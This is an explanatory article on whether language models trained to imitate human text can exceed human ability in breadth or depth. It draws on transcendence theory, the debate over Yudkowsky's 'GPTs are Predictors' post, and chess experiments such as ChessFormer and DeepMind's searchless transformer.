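# Superhuman breadth and superhuman depth in language models trained by imitation

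## What breadth, depth and imitation mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict an enormous body of human writing, including textbooks, court judgments, computer code and forum arguments. No person has mastered all of it. As Abreu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a chatbot built this way can discuss cryptography, international law and the work of Dostoevsky with equal competence. Hardly anyone can do the same, though a good cryptographer may still find what the chatbot says about cryptography unremarkable.

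A model has superhuman breadth if it does better than any single person across a range of fields taken together, even if the best specialist in each field beats it. It has superhuman depth if it solves the problems of one field better than the best human expert in that field. Researchers broadly agree that learning from many people's writing can produce breadth. They disagree about how far it can produce depth, and the disagreement starts from what the training rewards.

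### Prediction, sampling and reward

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token the writer used. It does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the writer's choice. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and large when the probability is very low.

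Suppose many documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and 70% of the writers continue with Canberra and 30% with Sydney. A model that assigns 70% and 30% to the two cities has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that assigns 99% to Canberra and 1% to Sydney is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39 because its loss is high whenever a writer continues with Sydney. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the writers give each answer, including the wrong one.

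Imitation training means training a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did, with no signal for whether it succeeded at their goal. The human text or actions that the model copies are called demonstrations. A base model is a language model that has had imitation training on text but no reinforcement learning.

Software generates text by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. With the probabilities unchanged, the model in the example will answer Sydney three times in ten. A setting called temperature, τ, adjusts the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the chance of Canberra rises from 70% to 84%, at 0.2 it is about 99%, and near zero the model almost always gives its most probable answer.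 Low-temperature sampling therefore favours whatever most writers wrote, and it would have made the model worse if most of them had believed the answer was Sydney.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, something outside the model scores the result (a won game, a proof that a checker accepts), and training strengthens the choices that led to high scores. A reward for correctly naming Australia's capital would move the model toward Canberra even if nine in ten writers had put Sydney, provided that the model tried Canberra often enough to collect the reward. Reinforcement learning can also use records of human behaviour, but *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that it then explicitly aims to improve on that behaviour and needs reward labels to do so, while imitation does not need them. Optimization beyond demonstrations is training or search that rewards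 outcomes, even when no human has shown how to reach them. Developers now routinely add it to language models after the imitation stage.

### An exam in fifty fields

Suppose 50 specialists, each from a different field, sit an exam that covers all 50 fields equally. Each scores 90% in their own field and 30% in the other 49, so each averages (90 + 49 × 30) / 50, or 31.2%. A model taking the same exam scores 80% in every field.

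| Who sits the exam | A specialist's home field | Each of the other 49 fields | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 90% | 30% | 31.2% |
| The model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All 50 specialists as a team, each answering their own field | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model outscores every person on the whole exam by almost 49 points, so it has superhuman breadth. But it has no superhuman depth, because each of the 50 specialists outscores it in their own subject.

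Real tests show gaps of this shape. *GPQA* (Rein and Bowman, 2023) reported results on 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on average and had unrestricted access to the web. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced a test covering 57 subjects. Unspecialized workers from an online marketplace scored 34.5% on it, against an estimated 89.8% for experts. The expert estimate combines 95th-percentile scores on the exams behind the questions with educated guesses where such data were missing. It therefore doesn't describe any actual person, and it resembles the bottom row of the table more than the top one.

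The bottom row matters because the model loses its advantage there. It easily beats one person but loses to a well-organized team. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes writers on general intelligence for confusing these two comparisons by treating the range of one educated adult as the same as the range that humanity covers by specializing. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the team as their standard, requiring an artificial superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. They concede that a system that only matches experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a lesser form of superintelligence. The model in the table is roughly such a system.

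An older scheme, in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), uses the same two words a little differently. It sorts AI systems on a grid by depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs on a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given threshold. "Superhuman" means outperforming every human. The chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish therefore count as superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 counts as general but only "emerging", which means about level with an unskilled person or somewhat better. The 80% model would not count as superhuman in any field, because a specialist outscores it in each one.

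Morris and colleagues also allow only two values for breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels of it. The imaginary exam supports their objection, because the score a model needs to beat the specialists depends on the number of fields. A model that scores 50% in every field ties with the specialists on a three-field exam and beats them all on an exam with four or more. With 50 fields, 32% in each is enough. Superhuman breadth can therefore be a very low standard, and a claim of it means little without both the list of fields and the level the model reached in them.

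The bar for superhuman depth, by contrast, is high and hard to locate. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose grading a system by the percentage of people it outscores in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They note that comparing it with the sample's top scorer would be more demanding, but that the uncertainty around that maximum score is hard to quantify. Such a sample will seldom include the best specialist in anything, so even a 99th-percentile result would not show whether the system has superhuman depth.

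### Transcendence as a formula

Zhang and colleagues put the comparison into mathematics. Let there be *k* experts, written f₁ to f_k, each of whom gives every possible answer to a question with some probability. A reward function assigns a value to each answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A test distribution, p_test, fixes which questions come up and how often. R stands for the reward that someone can expect on average over that test, and f̂ for the model that learned from the experts' answers. Transcendence is the case in which

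$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat{f}) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

that is, the model's expected reward is higher than that of the best single expert. The experts here are the people who produced the training data, who need not be the best people alive. The chess model with which Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea outplayed the amateurs it had copied and remained far below a grandmaster.

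Whether the inequality holds depends on the test distribution. If the questions are spread evenly over the 50 fields, the left-hand side is 80% and the right-hand side is 31.2%, so the inequality holds. If the questions are all about law, the right-hand side rises to 90% and the inequality fails. A model can therefore pass a test that mixes many fields through breadth alone. Depth requires the inequality to hold on a test from a single field, with that field's best living expert included in the comparison.

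One theorem in *Transcendence* concerns breadth alone. It assumes that each expert answers perfectly within one region of the questions and guesses at random everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the test includes questions from at least two regions, a model that copies these experts and samples at a low enough temperature will outscore all of them. On a test within one region, no model can outscore that region's expert, who already answers every question correctly.

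Zhang and colleagues first consider imitation without any temperature adjustment. In their simplest case, every expert answers every question equally often and the model has unlimited data. The model that minimizes cross-entropy then reproduces the average of the experts, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. In the 50-field exam, this model would score 31.2% in every field. It would match each specialist's overall score but score far lower than each specialist in that specialist's own field.

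Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, and Abreu and colleagues account for this in the formula by letting each expert's share of the text vary with the topic. If the specialist writes a share *w* of the text in a field, plain imitation scores 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*) there, which comes to 80% when *w* is five-sixths. Plain imitation can therefore produce the model in the table if most of the training text on each subject comes from people who know it. Even if specialists write every word, the score is at most 90%, because a weighted average of scores within one field cannot exceed the best expert's score in that field.

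Low-temperature sampling can raise the score above that ceiling, depending on why the specialist misses one question in ten. If the misses are random slips, Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass even a single expert, because the right answer remains the most probable one on every question and a low temperature selects it each time. This formally counts as depth if the expert is the best in the field. If instead the specialist does not know the answers, or the whole profession shares a mistake, the most probable answer is wrong and a low temperature only makes the model repeat it more reliably. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors offers no evidence that a model can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". A model that is deeper only because it avoids random slips is much less surprising than one that solves problems nobody could solve before,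 and we cannot distinguish the two from a single percentage.

### Speed, cost and copies

Machines also have advantages over people that increase their output without improving any answer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on controlling advanced AI, describes superintelligence as outperforming people in generality, quality, speed or other measures. Generality and quality are close to breadth and depth. Genewein and colleagues list processing speed and lossless copying as separate advantages of digital systems. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed apart from mental abilities. They grant that speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and the network.

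A thousand copies of the 80% model, each working a hundred times faster than a person, would complete a hundred thousand exams in the time the person took to complete one, but they would still score 80% on each. Falling prices also allow more work to be done without improving its quality. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if computing costs drop fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. The cheaper job would contain the same mistakes, but the economic effect could still be enormous.

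The separation is less clear when answers are easy to check. If an examiner accepts the best of a thousand attempts, speed and extra copies increase the score, so a fair comparison has to state how many attempts each side had. Tools raise the same problem, and Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems work under the same conditions, with the same instructions and access to outside help.

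Evaluating a claim that a model is superhuman therefore requires knowing whether it is superhuman in breadth or in depth, and which training signal produced the result. The first depends on whose score the model beat and on what mix of questions. The training signal is harder to establish, because most current models have had both imitation training and reinforcement learning, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. The most direct evidence comes from comparing a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, using the same questions and the same number of attempts.

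## Whether predicting human text stops at human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a base model isn't limited to human ability just because it learns only from what people wrote. He asks readers to imagine predicting the next word of every text on the internet, and then asks whether that task stops getting harder at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* begins with an acquaintance who assumed that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was limited in this way, but gave up the idea within minutes.

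### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. One entry might be "2021 = 43 × 47". Its author picked 43 and 47 and did one multiplication. A model reading from left to right gets 2021 first and has to predict 43, which means finding a factor. The simplest method is to try each prime in turn, which takes 14 divisions because 43 is the fourteenth prime.

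Suppose an author multiplies two primes and writes the result as "2021 = 43 × 47". The smaller prime factor of 2021 has to be one of the 14 primes below 45. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of 2.64 on the number 43, while a model that can factor has a loss close to zero. The loss therefore rewards skill at factoring, even though the author needed none. If the author had written "43 × 47 = 2021", the model would only have had to multiply.

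An author with a computer can multiply 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT won't manage this, but he uses the example to show that predicting a text can require more intelligence than its writer has. His similar example uses hashes, scrambled strings that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. If a web page prints a hash before its text, predicting the text means recovering it from the hash. Forging a convincing page is far easier, because the forger can choose any text and calculate its hash.

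The transcendence formula of Zhang and colleagues also gives a ceiling here. In the formula, the person who wrote the list counts as an expert who always answers "2021" with the right factors. A model that only equals this expert would still be better at factoring than any person who starts from the product.

Much ordinary writing reports something that the writer has seen and the reader has not. The results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. To predict such passages well, a model needs to know about the world they describe as well as the people who write them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) suggests that a model trained on people's observations of astronomical events could conceivably find cycles that the observers had missed, and so predict the sky better than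 they did. This would be superhuman depth learned from human records, but it requires the records to contain a pattern. If a page reports the result of a fair coin toss, for example, even a perfect model's average loss on that result is about 0.69 nats.

Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours writing passages that the model must predict word by word. He argues that if someone makes up a string of nonsense words, a mind that could give the next one a 20% probability would have to be much more capable than the speaker. He concludes that GPT's training task is harder than "being an actual human".

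### The case for a slowdown near human level

The opposing argument is that a base model's progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance, because the model improves by approximating what people write. It learns law from what lawyers write and strategy from what strategists write. Forecasters often say instead that there is nothing special about human performance, so an AI system that is improving quickly toward it will soon pass it. The opposing argument implies that they should not extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into the far-superhuman range. It still allows for a lot of superhuman breadth, since the model approximates the writing of humanity as a whole.

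It also accepts much of what Yudkowsky says, but only about an ideal text distribution. This distribution would give the true probability of every continuation of every human text, including texts that people could easily have written but didn't. It would reflect the psychology of every writer, and would probably also contain knowledge about the world that humanity lacks, such as which new scientific theories are plausible next steps. Almost certainly, no neural network of feasible size could reproduce it.

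Developers could at best train an approximation, using the text that exists, a finite network and finite computing power, perhaps all the world's computers for a year. If people have written about a subject only a few times, or have described it badly, the text may not contain enough information to settle what is true. Real models are worse than even this approximation because they have less text and smaller networks. Defenders of the slowdown compare them to a slightly drunk version of the approximation.

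A language model can also do only a limited amount of computation per token. It produces each token in a single forward pass, in which the numbers representing the text go once through the layers of the network. One pass is enough to look up stored knowledge and apply simple rules, but usually too little to work through a long procedure. People have a similar limit when they answer instantly. Most adults can recall that 3 × 7 is 21 but need long division to divide large numbers. Even a very strong base model should fail if, without writing out intermediate steps, it has to give the remainder from dividing one number of several hundred digits by another.

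Writing out the working relaxes this limit, because each new token brings another pass through the network. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguishes the network, which does a fixed amount of work per token, from the process of repeatedly sampling from it, which can carry out a far wider range of computations. But in Yudkowsky's list, 43 comes straight after 2021, with no room to write out 14 divisions. During training, the model therefore has to predict 43 without those extra passes, even if it could later find the answer by writing the divisions down.

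Defenders of the slowdown argument acknowledge exceptions. The argument covers abilities that a model takes from the text, such as knowing the law, but not abilities of the training process itself, such as finding patterns in language, which could improve well past the human level. Further training toward a measurable goal, or software that lets a model reflect and revise, could also raise performance further. Some text on the internet comes from computer programs, and a model that predicts the output of a statistics package is already doing something people can't do in their heads. The defenders therefore claim only that improvement from prediction alone should slow near the human level, and that further gains would need other methods.

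### What the loss rewards and what training finds

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different things. Yudkowsky's examples show what the loss rewards, while the slowdown argument is about what training finds with limited text and computing, and what people see when they sample from the trained model.

There is little disagreement that the loss for predicting internet text doesn't imply a cap at human intelligence. A commenter who disputes most of the rest of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepts this point. The commenter first objects to the comparison between GPT's task and being human, arguing that human brains also predict sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. For example, the physicists who detected the Higgs boson had to predict the combined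 results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. The commenter argues that the two tasks are equally hard if there is no limit on performance, but difficult to rank at realistic levels, because GPT-4 would fail at a person's daily life and a person would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He had written the post in response to people who thought that imitating human text could never produce abilities that humans lack. His critic agreed that those people were wrong but still thought that parts of the post justified this badly. A later reviewer defended the post as a claim about the direction of training, that the loss still falls if a model of roughly human ability gets better. That claim is correct, and the example of 2021 is enough to establish it.

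The critic's more important objection is that the loss is a poor guide to what a model will learn. A large prize doesn't make people better at predicting lottery numbers. A related discussion gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so the game is in one sense harder than most of mathematics, but a model trained on it would still win only a third of the time.

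A model's limited capacity also has to go where it reduces the loss most. Suppose that one token in a million comes from a list of factors, and that learning to factor would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 2.64. The average loss per token would fall by 0.00000264. Learning a point of punctuation that reduces the loss by only 0.01, but comes up once in a thousand tokens, would lower the average almost four times as much. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a set of personal notes, describes neural networks as lazy learners that pick up all the easy things before any of the hard ones. But the easy gains run out. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect that as a model masters details such as synonyms and formatting, a larger share of its capacity will go to the complex matters that still cause errors.

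The critic applies the same argument from simplicity to human mistakes. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the reasoning that led to it, and a random error can't be predicted however capable the model is. The critic concludes that neither kind of error requires the model to understand the person from some higher level, although Yudkowsky's argument suggests that predicting mistakes might.

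The critic thought training had produced something close to superhuman breadth by 2023. He or she called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all humanity, a task that doesn't suit a single human mind. The critic compared the model to Amazon's recommendation software, which serves a hundred million customers better than any person could, although someone who studied one customer closely would probably choose better for that customer. Similarly, if every person on Earth studied one other person's writing in depth, humanity would probably predict text better than GPT-4 did. The critic also judged GPT-4 worse than people at drawing general patterns from few examples. The critic guessed that the model had worked out some methods of its own and absorbed others from human text, but the proportions were unclear.

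One way to test this is to have a model predict how a news story ends, first directly and then by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning about it. If the second prediction is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take. If the first is better, the model has learned something about news that it didn't get by following human reasoning. A participant in the discussion expected each method to do better in some respects, because models have learned a lot about news stories that people never put into words. But the participant thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

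In September 2023, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* found many theoretical reasons to expect superhuman performance but little evidence of it. This was partly because many benchmarks used human labels as the right answers, so a model was marked wrong whenever it detected something the labellers had missed. Better benchmarks have not settled the question, because the models have also changed. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the abilities of a purely predictive GPT were an academic question by 2024, since developers were already adding artificial data and reinforcement learning.

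### What sampling shows

Sampling adds another limit. A perfect predictor has the true probabilities, so the text it produces at a temperature of 1 has the same statistics as human writing. Given the opening of a weak student's essay, it continues as a weak student would. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's mistakes, although she is less error-prone herself. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a sceptic concludes that text no human source would ever produce counts as a prediction error, however impressive.

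Whether a hidden ability shows therefore depends on the prompt. If someone gives the perfect predictor a 600-digit product of two primes, laid out as in Yudkowsky's list, the most probable continuation is the correct pair, because people who write such lists know the factors. The model then prints an answer that nobody could have worked out from the product alone. If the prompt is instead the title of a paper that claims to prove a theorem no mathematician has been able to prove, the most probable continuation is a flawed proof, because such papers are nearly always wrong. This holds even if the model could have found a sound proof.

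Imperfect models can also display less ability than their predictions suggest. Another comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* summarizes an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model may predict the next token of human text extremely well and still fail to write a long text, because its own mistakes become part of the text it has to continue. For example, ChatGPT might write in an analysis of a chess game that a player had captured the queen when the queen was still on the board. Chess books don't contain this sort of mistake, so the model has seen little text that shows how to continue after one, and it carries on as if the capture had happened. If each of the 100 statements in an analysis had a 1% chance of such a mistake and the model never corrected one, only about 37% of its analyses would be free of them. Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes, but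 notice and fix them. How much a model's mistakes compound depends on how often it does the same. Prediction alone may not teach this skill well, since authors usually remove their mistakes before they publish.

### Reaching knowledge that ordinary prompts leave out

A single prompt may lead a model to imitate only one kind of author, with that author's limited knowledge, so the model's breadth may show only across many prompts. If so, other methods, such as reinforcement learning or automated searches for better prompts, might bring that knowledge together. Anyone who claims that this could never be done has to rule out every possible method, which is hard to do.

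How hard it is to turn a model that imitates people into a superhuman system depends on how the network stores what it has learned. *What kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* sets out several hypotheses. Under one, the model estimates what kind of person wrote the prompt, then activates that person's beliefs and skills and suppresses the others. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) would then not easily produce a superhuman system. Under another, the model has a single superhuman store of ability and a table of constraints for each kind of writer, so relaxing the constraints might be enough. Experiments on reasoning models have since tested how much ability reinforcement learning can bring out.

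Training on many people's writing mostly adds breadth. A more promising source of depth is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but can't explain. For example, an experienced doctor may recognize an illness without being able to say how. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* argues that a model which accurately predicts such judgments must contain the knowledge behind them, so engineers could adapt the model to use that knowledge in ways the experts can't.

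### Predicting people abler than any seen so far

Prompting may also draw more ability out of a model than everyday use suggests. Hubinger and colleagues treat the existence of a prompt's text as evidence about the world, which the model uses to predict what would follow. They call this conditioning. If the prompt shows a researcher starting a project and then begins the report written a year later, the model has to predict what the year of work produced. They propose describing circumstances in which people would do better research than they have so far, and having the model predict the results.

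Hubinger and colleagues tested this on a small scale with GPT-3.5, using the problem of AI alignment, which is roughly how to make AI systems safe and beneficial. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution existed. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model produced text that claimed a full solution and began to outline one. The researchers caution that they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only what a document with that heading would be likely to contain. The model had also been fine-tuned, which makes the result harder to interpret.

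A prompt could instead carry a future date, such as 2050, so that the model would have to predict decades of further research. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present whatever the date, and Hubinger and colleagues suspected, without much confidence, that it treated text from the future as fiction. They suggested training on text labeled with its date and web address, so that a future date would look more genuine. They warned that if a model predicts only present-day text, no prompt of this kind will bring out an ability that nobody alive could plausibly have.

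Asking a model for better work also changes who the likely author is. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Suppose computers play 1% of recorded games, and one in ten of their games reaches some very high standard, compared with one in a million human games. A game of that standard then has a 99.9% chance of being a computer's. Asking a model for such a game therefore means asking it to predict a machine. Hubinger and colleagues consider predicting machines unsafe in general because the predicted machine may itself be dangerous.

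Hubinger and colleagues therefore restrict the method to what some conceivable group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They admit that it can't scale indefinitely, because asking for anything beyond this level practically guarantees that the model will predict what an AI would write. The limit is still well above the best living expert in most fields, so the method could in principle produce superhuman depth. But conditioning only selects among abilities the model already has, and predicting the outcome of five years' research may take far more computation than a forward pass allows. Step-by-step reasoning would supply more computation, but they see a serious problem in having the model reason as a person would, because the steps into which a person would divide a problem may not be the easiest ones for the model.

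## Board games: copying players and learning from wins

Board games allow a cleaner comparison of training signals than language models do. Researchers can train one program only on records of human games and another only on wins and losses, then have the two play each other. They can also use human rating scales to measure how far each program is above or below human players.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory of transcendence with a set of chess models called ChessFormer. They drew the training data from about a billion games people played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated below 1000, another from those below 1300, and a third from those below 1500, roughly the average rating on the site. Each model was a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, with 50 million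 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The models learned chess by predicting the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". Their training data didn't include images of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. It did include the result of each game, but the training didn't reward winning, so this was pure imitation training.

To measure each model's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They had already measured these levels' ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

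At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first was therefore 450 to 500 points stronger than anyone it had copied, and a player with that advantage can expect to score more than nine points in ten games. These models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The model trained on players rated below 1500 ended up about level with the best of them.

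Zhang and colleagues got the idea from an earlier program, Maia 1, which copied players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently played at about 1500. None of these programs comes close to superhuman depth. They show only that a model can play better than everyone it learned from without being rewarded for winning.

### Why a vote can beat every voter

Plain imitation averages the players it copies, so it can't outscore the best of *k* players. The proof takes one step. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible moves, of each move's probability times its reward. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards as well:

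$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the players and always plays the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if playing that move in every position would outscore the best player.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the vote with a beginner named Ben, who plays a match in front of an auditorium full of players rated 1000. Before each of his moves, the spectators shout suggestions, and Ben plays the one he hears most. Some overlook an attack on his queen, but most notice it. Each spectator blunders once or twice in a game, but they rarely all blunder at the same moment, so Ben plays better than any of them.

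The vote helps when players make different mistakes, but not when too many of them make the same one. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and every player finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 29 at random. Each wrong move then gets less than 2% of the probability, so a model imitating these players at a temperature near zero always plays the best move. Now suppose that 60% of the players make the same mistake, such as capturing a pawn and losing their queen as a result, and only 40% find the best move. A model imitating them at the same temperature makes that mistake every time.

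| What the players do | Best move at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% play the best move, the rest slip at random | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 40% play the best move, 30% make one mistake and 30% another | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| 40% play the best move, 60% fall for the same trap | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The middle row shows that the mistakes don't have to be careless. It could describe two groups of players, each with its own habitual mistake that its players make 60% of the time. Neither mistake is as common as the best move, so the model is always right even though every player is usually wrong. Abreu and colleagues use the term denoising for this skill of surpassing experts by cancelling out their independent mistakes.

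After about move 15 in a real chess game, nearly every position is new, so the model has no record of what other players did in it. It has to estimate what they would have done from positions that it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal representations of games and found that these captured which side was ahead, although nobody had given the model that information. This suggests that the model had learned more than a list of popular moves.

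### A few decisive positions

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in a game the improvement arose. They took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each move the model made, they also sampled 100 alternatives from it at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

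In most positions the temperature made little difference, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players lose, since they often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder at a critical point. Someone who blunders on one move in 20 has only a 13% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, the vote removes most of these mistakes. The model can then win many more games without making any move that would have surprised the players it copies.

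Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players' choices weren't diverse enough. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves a 1500 player, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Presumably most 1500 players don't consider or understand many of the moves that distinguish a 2000 player, so a vote among them wouldn't select those moves.

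They tested this by measuring the entropy of players' choices in common positions. Entropy is highest when players choose all legal moves equally often and zero when everyone plays the same move. On average, it was highest in the games of players rated below 1000, lower in those below 1300 and lowest in those below 1500, as the explanation predicts. But the measurement only works for positions that many players have faced, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game.

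Three models is also a very small sample, and all three finished with ratings near 1500. A network of this size, playing without a view of the board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training a much larger network on the same three sets of games would help to distinguish this explanation from the one about diversity.

Other tests support the role of temperature more generally. In an artificial task, Zhang and colleagues had five simulated experts label data, each with different random errors. A model trained on their labels surpassed the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers didn't compare these answers with those of the people whose writing the models had learned from, so the language test doesn't show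 transcendence.

All of this fits the caveat from Zhang and colleagues that removing errors is not evidence of new reasoning. Their theory assumes that a model is tested on the same kinds of situations it was trained on, and they would have to drop that assumption to cover reasoning or combining separate skills. The chess experiments also don't cover experts who know different subjects, where a model can gain by choosing the right specialist for each question (skill selection) or by combining facts that no one person knew all of (skill generalization).

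### Copying a superhuman chess program

Imitation can take a model much further if the player it copies is already superhuman. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess model trained at Google DeepMind to imitate Stockfish 16. Stockfish chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations and using a small neural network to judge the resulting positions. The researchers wanted to know whether a transformer could learn to make similar judgments without examining any continuations.

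"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. The positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions, producing about 15 billion estimates. This would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. To play, software runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

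The model trained on positions from human games, but it learned from Stockfish's estimates of how likely a move is to succeed rather than by copying people. It therefore had access to Stockfish's existing superhuman depth.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the model earned a rating of 2895, which is at grandmaster level. Its Lichess rating against programs was 2299. Stockfish, its teacher, had a rating of 2713, also earned against programs. Ratings from different groups of opponents are hard to compare, so the model's higher rating against people doesn't show that it surpassed Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, in which each pair played 400 games. It included Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against themselves.

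| Program | What it learned from | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | Evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | Yes | 2711 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | Self-play | No | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with search | Self-play | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | Self-play | No | 2418 |
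| Leela Chess Zero with search | Self-play | Yes | 2858 |

The transformer finished 412 rating points behind its teacher, Stockfish. It would score about 9% in a match between them, by the standard rating formula. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8%.

Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the model did so much better against people than against programs. One is that people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on, and the model had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning. It had learned to value every forced win at 100%, so it might switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To correct this, the researchers let Stockfish, whose evaluations the model was trained to predict, choose between the leading moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The model's ratings therefore reflect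 a little direct help from Stockfish.

A larger model might come closer to Stockfish. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million raised the tournament rating from 2025 to 2259, but doubling the size to 270 million added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further growth would close the gap. They consider the method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the program that supplies the evaluations. This is the opposite of the ChessFormer result, and denoising explains the difference. A vote among weak human players can cancel out many mistakes because they differ from person to person, but a single strong program makes far fewer mistakes that could be canceled out.

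Self-play also produced a strong network. Leela's value network, which estimates who is winning, learned this way and beat the transformer by more than 100 points without any search. Ruoss and colleagues caution that training is not the only difference between the two, since Leela also sees the game's earlier moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, which describes a later Leela design, adds that the DeepMind group was trying to distill a search algorithm into a network, while Leela's developers were optimizing for strength. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines another Leela network, BT4, which its developers rate at grandmaster level without search. In a small test from 2026, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

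### AlphaGo: imitation followed by self-play

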